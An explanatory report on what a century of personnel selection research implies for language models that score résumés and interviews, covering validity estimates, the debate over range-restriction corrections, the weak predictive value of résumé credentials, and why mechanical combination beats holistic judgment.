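# What research on personnel selection implies for language models that screen job candidates

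## What does it mean for a hiring screen to be valid, and what do language models do in hiring?

Personnel selection is the process by which an employer decides which applicants to hire. Psychologists have studied it for about a century, mostly by comparing people's scores when they applied with their later performance on the job. Employers now use large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, for some of this work. These models can take in a résumé or an interview transcript and return a score, a ranking or a summary.

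A company with 300 applications for one customer service manager job has to predict who would do the job well from what it can see now, such as a résumé, a test, or an interview. A recruiter who skims each résumé for thirty seconds is making such a prediction, and so is a program that scores each résumé out of 100. The company can check either prediction by recording the scores and later comparing how people with high and low scores perform in the job. Many employers receive far more applications. Goldman Sachs received 315,126 for its 2024 internships, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025), and such volumes explain much of the appeal of automation.

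### The vocabulary of selection

Psychologists use the term "criterion" for the later outcome that a screen should predict. For the customer service manager, it might be a supervisor's rating after a year, the number of complaints resolved, results in training, or whether the person is still in the job. The choice of criterion matters because a screen can predict who stays without predicting who performs well.

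Criterion-related validity, which selection researchers often shorten to "validity", is the correlation between candidates' scores and the criterion. Content validity rests on a comparison between what the screen scores and what the job requires. If the manager will spend the day answering angry customers, there is a good case that an exercise in answering an angry customer has content validity. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) describes a customer service exercise in which a program gave weight to words such as "apologize", "resolve" and "delivery". An employer can gather this kind of evidence before hiring anyone, but it gives no estimate of how closely scores track performance.

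Computer scientists sometimes use "criterion validity" to mean something else. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) define it as the share of résumé pairs in which a model picks the candidate with strictly more of the qualifications in the job advertisement. They built the pairs by adding qualifications to a basic résumé or deleting them, so they knew which candidate the model should pick. The test doesn't measure how well candidates would do the job. Passing it shows only that a model can match a résumé to an advertisement, and Castleman and colleagues call good results necessary but not sufficient.

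Reliability is how consistent a score is across occasions, raters or runs of the same model. A screen with low reliability cannot have high validity, because most of the variation in its scores is random error. Human raters agree only moderately, with Campion putting the correlation between them at about 0.60 and finding that machine scores agree with human scores about as well. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same résumé can get a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. High reliability alone is weak evidence of validity, since a program that scored applicants by the length of their surnames would also be perfectly reliable.

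In a structured assessment, assessors use the same job-related questions or dimensions for every candidate and rate the answers on defined scales, such as a five-point scale with a written description of what earns a 1, a 3 or a 5. In an unstructured interview, by contrast, the interviewer talks freely with the candidate and then forms an overall impression.

Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another, whatever the employer intended. If 60 of 150 male applicants get through the résumé stage and only 30 of 150 female applicants do, the screen has an adverse impact on women. US regulators use the ratio of the two rates, here one half, as a rule of thumb. Under US federal law, as Campion explains, the employer must then show that the screen is job related. Adverse impact alone does not determine whether the screen is valid or lawful.

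### What a correlation of 0.2 or 0.4 means

A correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the scores carry no information about later performance, and at 1 they rank applicants exactly as they would perform. The correlations for hiring screens are well below 1. Campion reports a typical correlation of about 0.20 for tests of mental ability, or about 0.40 after statistical correction, and a comparable level for machine-scored assessments.

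The correction is meant to undo two distortions that make the observed correlation understate any real relationship. First, supervisors' ratings are unreliable. Second, the employer sees the work only of people it hired, whose scores vary less than those of the whole pool, a narrowing called range restriction. The corrected figure is the operational validity, and researchers disagree about how large a correction the data justify.

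Suppose that scores and later performance both follow a bell curve for the 300 applicants. If the screen is worthless (a correlation of zero), 75 of the 150 applicants with the highest scores would also be among the 150 best performers. That number rises to about 85 with a correlation of 0.20 and about 95 with 0.40. If two applicants are picked at random, the one with the higher score would be the better worker about 56% of the time with a correlation of 0.20 and 63% with 0.40.

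These odds are poor for any single applicant, but an employer usually hires fewer than half of its applicants. If it hires only from the top tenth of scores, the average hire would perform at about the 64th percentile of the whole pool with a correlation of 0.20 between scores and performance, and at about the 76th with a correlation of 0.40. A firm that fills hundreds of posts a year gains a good deal from this, but it still rejects many people who would have done well.

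### Four uses of language models

In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review built around 40 representative works, Zhao and Wei (2026) complain that the phrase "AI match score" covers several distinct decisions. A system may estimate whether a person meets the stated requirements, predict whether a recruiter will reply, or rank the candidates on a shortlist. Most uses of language models in selection fall into four categories.

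The most familiar use is scoring or ranking résumés. A recruiter, or a program acting for the recruiter, gives the model a job description and one or more résumés and asks for a pass or fail, a number, marks against a rubric, a choice between two candidates, or a ranking of the whole pile. This step usually removes more people than any other, and does so on the least evidence, because a résumé contains only what the applicant chose to put in it.

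Other systems rate answers to set questions. The candidate types or records replies, software turns any speech into text, and the model scores the text. Campion's review includes a 2024 study by Liff and colleagues in which a machine-learning system scored recorded video interviews on competencies such as adaptability and communication. Campion reports that scoring faces or tone of voice adds little to prediction, and that few reputable vendors still offer products that do this, because public hostility creates legal risk.

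A model can also conduct the interview. The World Economic Forum article describes, and promotes, a system from the company micro1 that talks with candidates in real time and adapts its questions to their answers. Only the top scorers continue to a human interviewer. Adapting the questions makes the conversation more natural but the interview less structured, since two candidates for the same job may answer different questions.

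The last use is summarising a résumé or an interview transcript for the recruiter, who then decides. HR professionals surveyed by the US-based Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM) rate interview summaries as low risk because the notes only support a human evaluation. That rating may understate the risk. A summary determines which facts the recruiter sees, and because it yields no score, nobody can correlate it with later performance. To test the effect of summaries, an employer would have to compare recruiters' decisions with and without them.

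Products increasingly combine these functions. Zhao and Wei use the term "recruiting agent" only for a system that keeps track of a case, uses tools such as web search, and chooses its own next step. None of the works they coded shows that such a system can safely make the final employment decision.

### Prompted models and trained models

Two programs can show a recruiter the same thing, a number beside a name, and have arrived at it in entirely different ways.

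To build a trained model, developers start with records that pair what earlier applicants wrote or said with a rating or a later outcome. Software turns the text into numbers, such as counts of words and phrases, and a statistical procedure finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings or outcomes. The developers then test those weights on records they held back. In a 2016 study that Campion co-wrote, such a model scored applicants' accounts of their past accomplishments, and its scores matched those of trained human raters about as closely as the raters' scores matched one another. In 2019, Sajjadiani and colleagues used job applications to predict schoolteachers' performance and turnover.

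An employer who prompts a general model does not train it further. The employer writes an instruction, pastes in the job description and the résumé, and reads the reply. Nothing in this procedure ties a score of 8 to any worker's later performance. The scores may still be good, because the model's training text includes a vast amount of writing about jobs and careers, and some of what it learned from that text may well bear on who succeeds. But that hypothesis still needs to be tested, and a trained model's record does not test it.

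Campion counts nearly 20 studies since 2016 in the leading journals, and concludes that machine scoring predicts performance as well as existing procedures or better, without increasing adverse impact. Those studies used models that researchers had fitted to ratings or outcomes. Campion is much more guarded about general language models, arguing that they are unlikely to match purpose-built models, that the relevant studies were still in progress, and that laypeople should not yet use them for scoring. That forecast dates from mid-2025 and models have improved since, so it is no substitute for data. Evidence about general models doesn't carry over to fitted ones either. An audit that finds errors in a prompted chatbot is little evidence about a model that a vendor fitted to ten years of performance records.

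Trained models also differ in what they learned from. A model fitted to interviewers' ratings learns to reproduce those ratings, including the interviewers' mistakes, whereas a model fitted to sales figures or retention learns something closer to the criterion. Campion therefore advises employers to make sure that past ratings were valid before training a model on them. Castleman and colleagues similarly argue that agreement with humans is a poor standard for testing a machine, because human decisions can be invalid and biased. A language model that a vendor has tuned on ratings or outcomes is also a trained model, but its training data may have come from another employer's staff. Campion recommends evaluating such generic products rather than assuming they are accurate.

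No one seems to know how common it is to screen candidates with a model that has only been prompted for the task. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies use general models "out-of-the-box", and cite anecdotal evidence that individual recruiters do so without their employer's approval. They add that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get.

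### How many employers use AI to screen

The most informative numbers come from a December 2025 SHRM survey for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the HR professionals who took part, 39% said their HR function had adopted AI, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had AI somewhere in HR. The most common recruiting use was writing job descriptions, at 20%. AI was used to rank applications against job requirements by 16% of HR professionals, and to score the fit between people and openings by 11%. Interview summaries were at 7%, as were chatbots that answer candidates' questions and collect basic screening information. SHRM's list of recruiting uses doesn't include rating interview answers or interviews that a model conducts, so there are no comparable figures for those two.

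These numbers are unweighted answers from one panel. The SHRM methodology gives 1,722 respondents, while the main report refers to 1,908. "AI" here also includes software older than language models. In the same survey, 56% said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments, which bears directly on validity.

An earlier SHRM survey, from February 2025, found that 43% of organisations used AI in HR. It also reported that 51% used it for recruiting and 44% used it to screen résumés. Since 51% is more than 43%, it must be a share of the organisations that already use AI in HR, and the 44% appears to be a share of those that use it in recruiting. If so, roughly one organisation in ten uses AI to screen résumés, far fewer than the 44% suggests when quoted alone.

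Companies that sell hiring or job-search products report much higher figures, largely because they ask a broader question.

- Bramwell, in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, reports a 2026 poll of 1,000 US hiring managers for the résumé company Resume Genius: 79% said their companies use AI somewhere in hiring, but only 35% named screening or ranking applications.
- Resume Now's *AI & Hiring Trends 2025* (2025) has 91% of employers using AI, from a survey of about 900 hiring professionals, in a count that runs from résumé screening to scheduling interviews.
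- MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, from another résumé builder, puts the share using AI in hiring decisions at 73%, again from 1,000 hiring managers.
- Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go*, an undated post about employers in a candidate-experience benchmark, asked specifically about screening, matching or ranking, and found 39% in North America and 19% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

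Some of the most quoted figures have no visible source. The World Economic Forum article cites nothing for its claims that about 88% of companies use AI for initial screening and that more than 90% of employers filter or rank applications automatically. Castleman and colleagues repeat the 90% figure with the word "allegedly", and the article is one of their two references for it. Two older figures come from Charlotte Burrows, then chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. According to GBH's *AI can lead to employment discrimination* (2023), she said at a hearing in January 2023 that 83% of employers and 99% of Fortune 500 companies used "some form of automated tool". That phrase covers simple keyword filters. CDIA's *Unofficial Transcript Annotated* (2023) has gaps at this point in the hearing, and shows a source only for a different and much smaller figure, SHRM's finding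 that nearly one in four medium-sized employers used automation or AI in hiring.

The traceable North American figures for screening or ranking are roughly one in ten organisations in early 2025, about one in six HR professionals at the end of that year, and somewhat more than a third of hiring managers or benchmark participants. None of these surveys separates language models from other software.

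### What selection research can ask of a language model

An employer can test a language model as a screen without understanding how it works internally, just as it can test an interviewer. It needs the model's scores and the candidates' later outcomes. It can check whether scores correlate with later performance and whether the same candidate gets the same score twice. It can also check whether the model's ratings show the errors that psychologists have documented in human raters, and whether structure reduces those errors as it does for people. If some groups pass at lower rates, the question is whether the employer can show that the screen is job related. Zhao and Wei warn that a better result on a company's private hiring records is evidence about that task, and does not prove better hires or better job performance. Even a sound validity coefficient, such as 0.30, has to be compared with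 what a structured interview, a work sample or a ten-minute test would have achieved with the same applicants.

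## Which selection methods predict job performance, and how well?

For more than two decades, the standard comparison of selection methods was a table in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998). It covers 19 methods and, for most of them, reports a single operational validity based on a meta-analysis, which pools the correlations from many studies. Handwriting analysis had a validity of 0.02. Tests of general mental ability had a validity of 0.51, the same as structured interviews and slightly below work samples. Schmidt and Hunter still based their advice mainly on ability tests, because the tests are cheap, suit any job, and have been examined in thousands of studies.

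In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined earlier meta-analyses and concluded that researchers had adjusted many of the correlations upwards by too much. Most of the methods that had ranked high still did, but their estimated correlations with job performance fell by 0.10 to 0.20, and structured interviews now ranked first.

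### The old and new estimates

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set the two lists side by side in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. These are the figures for ten of the methods.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Spread across studies (standard deviation) | Black–White difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
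| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Biodata, empirically keyed | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 (later 0.23) | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Assessment centres | 0.37 | 0.29 (later 0.33) | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Biodata, rationally keyed | none | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
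| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.49 |

In a work sample, the applicant does a piece of the job, such as repairing a machine or answering a complaint. In an assessment centre, used mostly for managers, trained observers watch applicants do a set of simulated tasks. Biodata questionnaires ask every applicant the same questions about their past. In an empirically keyed questionnaire, each answer is weighted by how well earlier workers who gave it went on to perform. In a rationally keyed one, experts decide what each answer is worth. Schmidt and Hunter gave a single figure for both kinds of biodata questionnaire.

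The last column gives the gap between the average scores of White and Black test takers, in standard deviations. Some of these gaps come from samples of employees or mixed groups, so they are only roughly comparable. Ability tests have the largest gap, so their lower validity matters for the trade-off between validity and diversity.

Methods built around a particular job now rank highest. Structured interviews, job knowledge tests and work samples measure something close to the work itself, while tests of ability or personality measure a general trait that should help with the work. Job-specific methods have practical limits. An employer can't give a job knowledge test to school leavers it plans to train, and structured interviews take too long for a first pass through thousands of applicants. Empirically keyed biodata require data on many past workers to set the weights.

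Validities also vary widely around these averages. For structured interviews, the middle 80% run from 0.18 to 0.66, and Sackett and colleagues suggest thinking of the average as "plus or minus .24". Part of that variation must arise because any interview with fixed questions and a rating scale can be called structured, whether or not anyone studied the job before writing the questions. The studies also differ in what they count as good performance. Empirically keyed biodata have a slightly lower average than structured interviews but a much higher low end, 0.26, so a cautious employer might prefer them. For unstructured interviews the low end is −0.01, which means that in about one in ten settings their validity would be roughly zero or negative.

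The estimate for cognitive ability has changed again since 2022. The older estimates rest on studies at least fifty years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an observed correlation of 0.16 and a corrected one of 0.22. The 0.23 in the table comes from an earlier conference version. One hypothesis is that the correlation is lower because manufacturing jobs dominated the old data, whereas supervisors now also rate people on teamwork and helpfulness, which ability predicts less well. Sackett, who helped write the new meta-analysis, is not neutral in this debate.

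Nearly all these figures show how well a method predicts supervisors' ratings of overall performance. The ranking of methods could change if performance were measured another way. For example, ability tests have long been the best predictor of how much people learn in training, though nobody had re-examined those figures for overcorrection when Sackett and colleagues wrote in 2023.

### Why the figures fell

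The dispute is about how to use the correlation found in a study to estimate the one an employer would get with a full pool of applicants. This estimate requires two steps.

The first step allows for unreliable supervisor ratings. Researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(criterion reliability)

With an observed correlation of 0.20 and a reliability of 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.20 divided by the square root of 0.60 (0.775), or 0.26. Both sides accept this step, but an employer who picks the lower of two reliability estimates gets a higher validity. Ratings of managers, for example, have a reliability of only about 0.46, which would give 0.29. This lower reliability is also why the estimate for assessment centres later rose from 0.29 to 0.33.

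The second step corrects for range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among people already hired. The usual correction needs one more number, U, which is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people studied. If r is the correlation after the first step, then:

operational validity = U × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Suppose that applicants' scores had 1.5 times the spread of the scores in the study. Then 0.26 becomes 0.39 ÷ 1.04, or 0.37. The two steps have nearly doubled the observed 0.20, and more than half of the increase comes from the second. Campion's figures for ability tests, 0.20 before correction and about 0.40 after, imply a correction of roughly this size. (Strictly, the formula applies when the employer hired on the test alone. Other versions exist for other cases, and they need more information.)

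The formula is sound, but it needs a value for U. Calculating U requires the scores of all applicants, including those the employer turned away, and only studies that tested applicants have them. In many of those studies, employers used the test to help decide whom to hire, so the restriction was heavy. About 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses are instead concurrent studies, in which researchers test current employees and compare their scores with their ratings. Researchers had been applying the U from the applicant studies to all the studies, including the concurrent ones.

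That overcorrects. Suppose a company gives a new reasoning test to customer service staff it hired years ago by interview. Their scores vary less than applicants' scores only to the extent that the interview happened to pick people who are good at the test. If the company hired the top tenth of applicants by interview, and interview ratings correlate at 0.50 with test scores, the variance of the test scores falls by about a fifth (0.83 × 0.50², where 0.83 is the reduction in the variance of the interview ratings). The standard deviation falls by only 11%, so U is about 1.12 and the corrected validity is 0.29. Using 1.5 instead would give 0.37.

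For U to reach 1.5 in this example, the interview and the test would have to correlate at about 0.82, which would make them nearly the same test. Sackett and colleagues say that different types of selection method almost always correlate below 0.50, and argue that range restriction has little effect until the correlation reaches about 0.70. They therefore recommend skipping the second step when there is no good estimate of U, and telling the employer that the result is probably a little low.

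The figure of 1.5 and the 0.51 for ability tests both come from John Hunter's analysis, in the early 1980s, of US government studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery. Hunter had no applicant scores, so he pooled employees from all the jobs and treated them as the applicants for each one. Scores in the pooled group had about 50% more spread than scores within a typical study. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, repeated the analysis on a newer set of studies of the same tests. The older and newer sets each included about 38,000 people. They first reduced the pooled spread by 10%, because the applicants for any one job are more alike than the whole workforce. The applicants' spread was then only 6% larger than the employees'. A separate reanalysis of Hunter's older studies, with the same 10% adjustment, implies about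 16%. In the worked example, ratios of 1.06 and 1.16 give 0.27 and 0.30.

Overcorrection doesn't explain every drop in the table. Schmidt and Hunter didn't correct for range restriction in work samples or job knowledge tests, because the data didn't allow it. The drop for work samples from 0.54 to 0.33 must therefore have another cause, most likely newer studies.

### The case against the new estimates

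Critics mainly object that Sackett and colleagues replaced one large correction for every study with no correction for most methods, which is also an assumption. Few critics defend applying the large correction to every study.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, made this case in the journal that had published the new estimates, and described settings in which current employees' scores would be heavily restricted. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, add that the amount of restriction depends on the selection method. The spread of scores among the people studied is typically about 70% of the unrestricted spread for ability tests and about 90% for personality tests. In the worked example, correcting for this would raise 0.26 to 0.36 for an ability test but only to 0.28 for a personality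 test, so leaving out the correction would lower the estimates for ability tests most. They argue that missing data on applicants are not evidence that restriction is absent. They would estimate the applicants' spread by taking the spread in national test norms for job applicants and reducing it by a suitable amount. The 10% figure for that reduction comes from a 1994 study that Sackett co-wrote.

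Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that employers select for ability even when they never test it. They ask for degrees and hold interviews, both of which correlate with ability, and people drift towards jobs that match what they can do. Kulikowski also objects that the two ability figures cover different sets of jobs. Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 was for jobs of medium complexity, within a range from 0.23 for unskilled work to 0.58 for professional and managerial work, while the new 0.31 combines all jobs. A small firm can also buy a ready-made ability test, but it would have to develop its own structured interview because there is no standard one to buy.

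Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) criticize the ranking itself in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*. Some of the new figures are corrected for range restriction and others aren't, so a gap between two methods may come from that inconsistency. The ranking also mixes traits, such as ability, with techniques, such as interviews. An interview can measure ability, knowledge, friendliness or all three, and its validity depends on which it measures.

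Sackett and colleagues have replied several times. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023), they favour correction whenever the information exists. But in most of the studies behind a meta-analysis, nobody recorded how the employees were hired. Sackett and colleagues also consider the heavily restricted settings that Oh, Le and Roth describe to be uncommon.

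Oh, Mendoza and Le quote a 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues as finding similar observed validities in studies of applicants and of current employees, as one would expect if range restriction were similar in both. Sackett and colleagues reply that the quotation leaves out half of the sentence. For ability tests, the 1984 paper reported correlations of 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 among applicants hired without the test, and 0.26 among applicants hired using the test. The correlation is lowest where employers used the test to select, which fits Sackett and colleagues' account. The three groups of studies could differ in other ways, so this pattern supports their account but doesn't prove it.

 

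*Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2025) replies to Bobko and colleagues that "conservative estimation" means only declining to correct an estimate without a sound basis, and that most of their objections concern other choices.

The case against a uniform correction is strong because critics mostly accept its arithmetic. Sackett and colleagues expect their own figures to be modest underestimates, which weakens the case for assuming no range restriction at all. If applicants' ability scores have 16% more spread than employees' scores, as the reanalysis of Hunter's data implies, the estimate for ability tests rises from 0.31 to about 0.35. Similar corrections would raise the estimates for some other methods too, so small differences in rank mean little, and an employer has no good reason to prefer a method at 0.33 to one at 0.31.

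Structured interviews are at or near the top of both lists, well ahead of unstructured ones, and years of experience is close to the bottom of both.

### What a higher validity buys

Schmidt and Hunter give a formula for the benefit of a selection method, compared with hiring applicants at random:

gain per hire = validity × average score of those hired × standard deviation of performance

The average score of the people hired is measured in standard deviations above the mean of all applicants. If an employer hires the top 20% and scores follow a bell curve, that average is 1.40. A structured interview, with a validity of 0.42, then raises the average hire's performance by 0.59 standard deviations, to about the 72nd percentile of the applicant pool. An unstructured interview, with a validity of 0.19, raises it by 0.27, to about the 60th percentile. Choosing by years of experience, with a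 validity of 0.07, raises it by 0.10.

Schmidt and Hunter estimate that the standard deviation of workers' yearly output is worth at least 40% of the average salary for the job. For a job that pays $40,000, that is $16,000, so the structured interview would add about $9,400 a year in output per hire and the unstructured one about $4,300. These figures exclude the cost of the interviews and assume that everyone who gets an offer accepts it.

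Validity can matter more than having many applicants to choose from. Hiring the top half of applicants by structured interview improves expected job performance by about 0.34 standard deviations, more than hiring the top fifth by unstructured interview. But the gain depends on the validity the employer achieves. With a validity of 0.18, the low end of the range for structured interviews, hiring the top fifth gains only 0.25 standard deviations, slightly less than hiring the top fifth by an average unstructured interview.

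The revision matters less when employers combine methods. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every combination of five common methods, and the average fell only from 0.51 with the old figures to 0.47 with the new ones. But ability tests now add less to a combination. Removing the ability test from a set of six methods lowers validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the old figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new ones.

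### What a résumé contains

Résumés are not among the methods at the top of the table. A typical résumé lists employers, job titles, dates, qualifications and perhaps grades, and briefly describes what the applicant did in each job. Researchers have studied most of these items separately.

Work experience is the criterion employers ask for most visibly, often as a minimum number of years. In *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) pooled 81 samples and found a corrected correlation of 0.06 between experience before hiring and job performance. The correlation was 0.11 with performance in training and zero with turnover, so experienced hires were no more likely to stay. Even experience in similar tasks, jobs or occupations correlated with job performance at only 0.07. Experience predicted performance somewhat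 better when people had just started the job, though few studies looked at this.

Among people an employer would consider hiring, additional years of experience predict performance poorly. These results don't show that a novice can do skilled work, because everyone in the studies had been hired, and an employer that insists on experience hires few people without any. In *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019), a university press release about the study, Van Iddekinge advises employers to find better ways to measure experience rather than ignore it.

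Education predicts performance slightly better, depending on the measure. Schmidt and Hunter estimated a validity of 0.10 for years of education. *Making the grade?* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) found an average validity of 0.21 for grades and other measures of academic performance, with the middle 80% of validities between 0.04 and 0.37. Validity rose into the 0.30s and 0.40s for courses close to the future job, such as a practicum in which teachers watch students do the work. Official records predicted performance better than grades that applicants reported themselves, as they do on résumés.

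The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Evaluating Job Applicants* (2014) reviewed how federal agencies judge training and experience. It advises agencies not to base hiring decisions on years of experience, the number of training courses, grade averages or the contents of résumés, because these are weak proxies for what a person can do. Later evidence on grades suggests that this advice underrates job-relevant coursework, but the Board's reasons for avoiding the other measures are convincing. Applicants may misremember or exaggerate what they did, may not have learned from it, or may have learned things that don't apply to the new job.

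The same education and experience can be much more informative if the employer asks about them differently. *Validity of Three E&E Rating Methods* (Lyons, 1992) compares three ways of rating them. In the point method, a rater awards points for the type and length of each. In the knowledge, skills and abilities method, a rater compares the applicant's knowledge, skills and abilities with those that a job analysis shows are needed. The behavioural consistency method also starts from a job analysis, but raters compare applicants' achievements with benchmark examples. Schmidt and Hunter estimate a validity of 0.11 for the point method and 0.45 for behavioural consistency.

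Sackett and colleagues give no new estimate for either figure, and 0.45 may be too high for the same reasons as other figures from 1998. But overcorrection is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. For the customer service manager's job, the point method might give two applicants the same score for five years in similar posts. The behavioural consistency method would ask each of them to describe the worst service failure they had to fix, what they did and how it turned out. The federal review also rates such accomplishment records as useful. The program that Campion helped to build in 2016 scored accounts of this type, so its success is weak evidence that a program can score ordinary résumés well.

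Results for biodata, which are questionnaires about applicants' backgrounds, support the same conclusion. The questionnaires cover much of the same ground as a résumé, yet their scores correlate with job performance at 0.38 when the weights come from the records of past workers and 0.22 when they come from expert opinion. They also ask every applicant the same questions, whereas one applicant may mention a sales record on a résumé and another with a better record may leave it out.

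### The limit on any reader of a résumé

A résumé score would correlate as highly as possible with job performance if it equaled the average performance of all the applicants who might submit that résumé. Applicants with identical résumés would still perform differently, and no recruiter or language model could tell them apart from the résumé alone.

Nobody knows how high that limit is, but it appears to be low for a résumé that contains only credentials. If years of experience, years of education and grades had validities of 0.07, 0.10 and 0.21 and were uncorrelated with one another, the best weighted combination of the three would have a validity of about 0.24 (the square root of the sum of their squares). This is only a rough estimate, because the three figures come from different studies with different corrections.

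Some real résumés also describe achievements in detail, and a reader who understands those descriptions could predict job performance better than one who counts years or matches keywords. Understanding them is the most plausible way for a language model to improve on older screening software. But these descriptions are also where applicants differ most in what they choose to include and how well they write, and neither is the same as being good at the job.

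A reader can easily predict performance less well than the résumé allows, by giving weight to things that don't matter or by scoring the same résumé differently on different days. A better model can reduce these errors, but it can't supply facts that the applicant didn't give. Two applicants might both write that they "managed a support team of 12 for four years", when one halved complaints and the other drove away half the team. The employer would have to ask a further question to tell them apart.

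## Why do unstructured human judgments of candidates predict poorly?

People collect information about candidates fairly well, but they lose much of its value when they combine it. Employers who ask better questions still have to interpret the answers, and most interviewers do this in their heads, forming an impression from the conversation, the résumé and perhaps a test score. The low validity of unstructured interviews means this impression is usually a poor guide to how the person will perform.

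*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining information. In holistic judgment, which the paper calls clinical, a person reaches a conclusion by thinking the information over, sometimes with colleagues. In mechanical combination, a fixed procedure, such as an equation, produces the conclusion. An employer who asks three interviewers to rate a candidate and then adds up the ratings is combining them mechanically, even though each rating is a human opinion.

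### Judgment against formula

Psychologists were arguing in the 1920s about whether personal judgment improves hiring decisions. Viteles wrote in 1925 that a "clinical point of view" should supplement test scores, and Freyd replied a year later that personal interpretation would bring prejudice into hiring. Highhouse (2008), in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, sides with Freyd and cites Sarbin's 1943 study of University of Minnesota students. Predictions from a formula that used school rank and an aptitude test correlated at 0.45 with the students' later success. When counsellors added their judgment, the correlation fell to 0.35. Highhouse leaves out a second group in the same study, for whom the correlation was 0.70 with the formula and 0.69 with the counsellors' judgment.

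Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* systematically compared how well experts and formulas predict when given the same information about the same people. In the studies Meehl reviewed, the formula nearly always did at least as well as the expert. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so near ties were also common.

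The best evidence on hiring comes from *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), which pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of workers and students. Each study compared an expert with a formula on the same criterion and, as far as possible, the same information. The experts had all the information the formula used and often knew more about the candidates. They also knew the jobs and the organisations.

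Formulas predicted job performance with an average correlation of 0.44 across nine samples, compared with 0.28 for experts. For performance in training, the averages were 0.31 and 0.16, though from only two samples, and for university grades they were 0.58 and 0.48. Kuncel and colleagues did not correct any of these figures for unreliable criteria or range restriction. Experts did better in some comparisons, including a study of 38 graduate students in which faculty ratings reached a correlation of 0.74 and the formula 0.54.

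Researchers often choose a formula's weights to fit the same people they then test it on, which makes the formula look more accurate than it is. When Kuncel and colleagues made their strictest adjustment for this, the formula's correlation with job performance fell from 0.44 to 0.40, and its advantage in predicting promotion disappeared. But in five of the nine job performance samples, the formula weighted every score equally, so no weights were fitted, and it still predicted better than the experts in all five. Weighted by sample size, the average correlations in those samples are 0.32 for the formula and 0.22 for the experts. This smaller gap is the safer estimate, and it is still large for a change that requires only some arithmetic.

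### What inconsistency costs

Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik set out in the 1950s. A judge can't see future performance, so they must rely on cues such as an interview answer, a test score or a line in a résumé. The judge weights each cue, and three quantities determine how accurate the judgments are.

- Predictability is the correlation between performance and the best weighted combination of the cues.
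- The match is the correlation between predictions from the judge's usual weights and predictions from the best weights.
- Consistency is the correlation between the judge's actual judgments and the ones that the judge's usual weights would produce.

If the judge's departures from those usual weights carry no useful information, then:

accuracy = predictability × match × consistency

Suppose that predictability is 0.50, the match is 0.80 and consistency is 0.70. Accuracy, the product of the three, is 0.28. If a spreadsheet applied the judge's own weights to every candidate, consistency would rise to 1 and accuracy to 0.40. Replacing the judge's weights with the best ones would add another 0.10. In this example, inconsistency lowers accuracy slightly more than wrong beliefs about what matters.

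Averaging the ratings of several judges recovers some of the lost accuracy. If four judges use the same weights and their lapses are independent, their average rating has an accuracy of about 0.36. Averaging would help less if the judges talked before rating, because they would start to share one another's mistakes.

The judge's departures could, of course, be insights. The full equation therefore has a second term:

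C × √(1 − predictability²) × √(1 − consistency²)

Here C is the correlation between the judge's departures and the part of performance that the weighted cues don't predict. In the example, the judge would need a C of about 0.19 to do as well as the spreadsheet. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth in which C was typically zero or very small.

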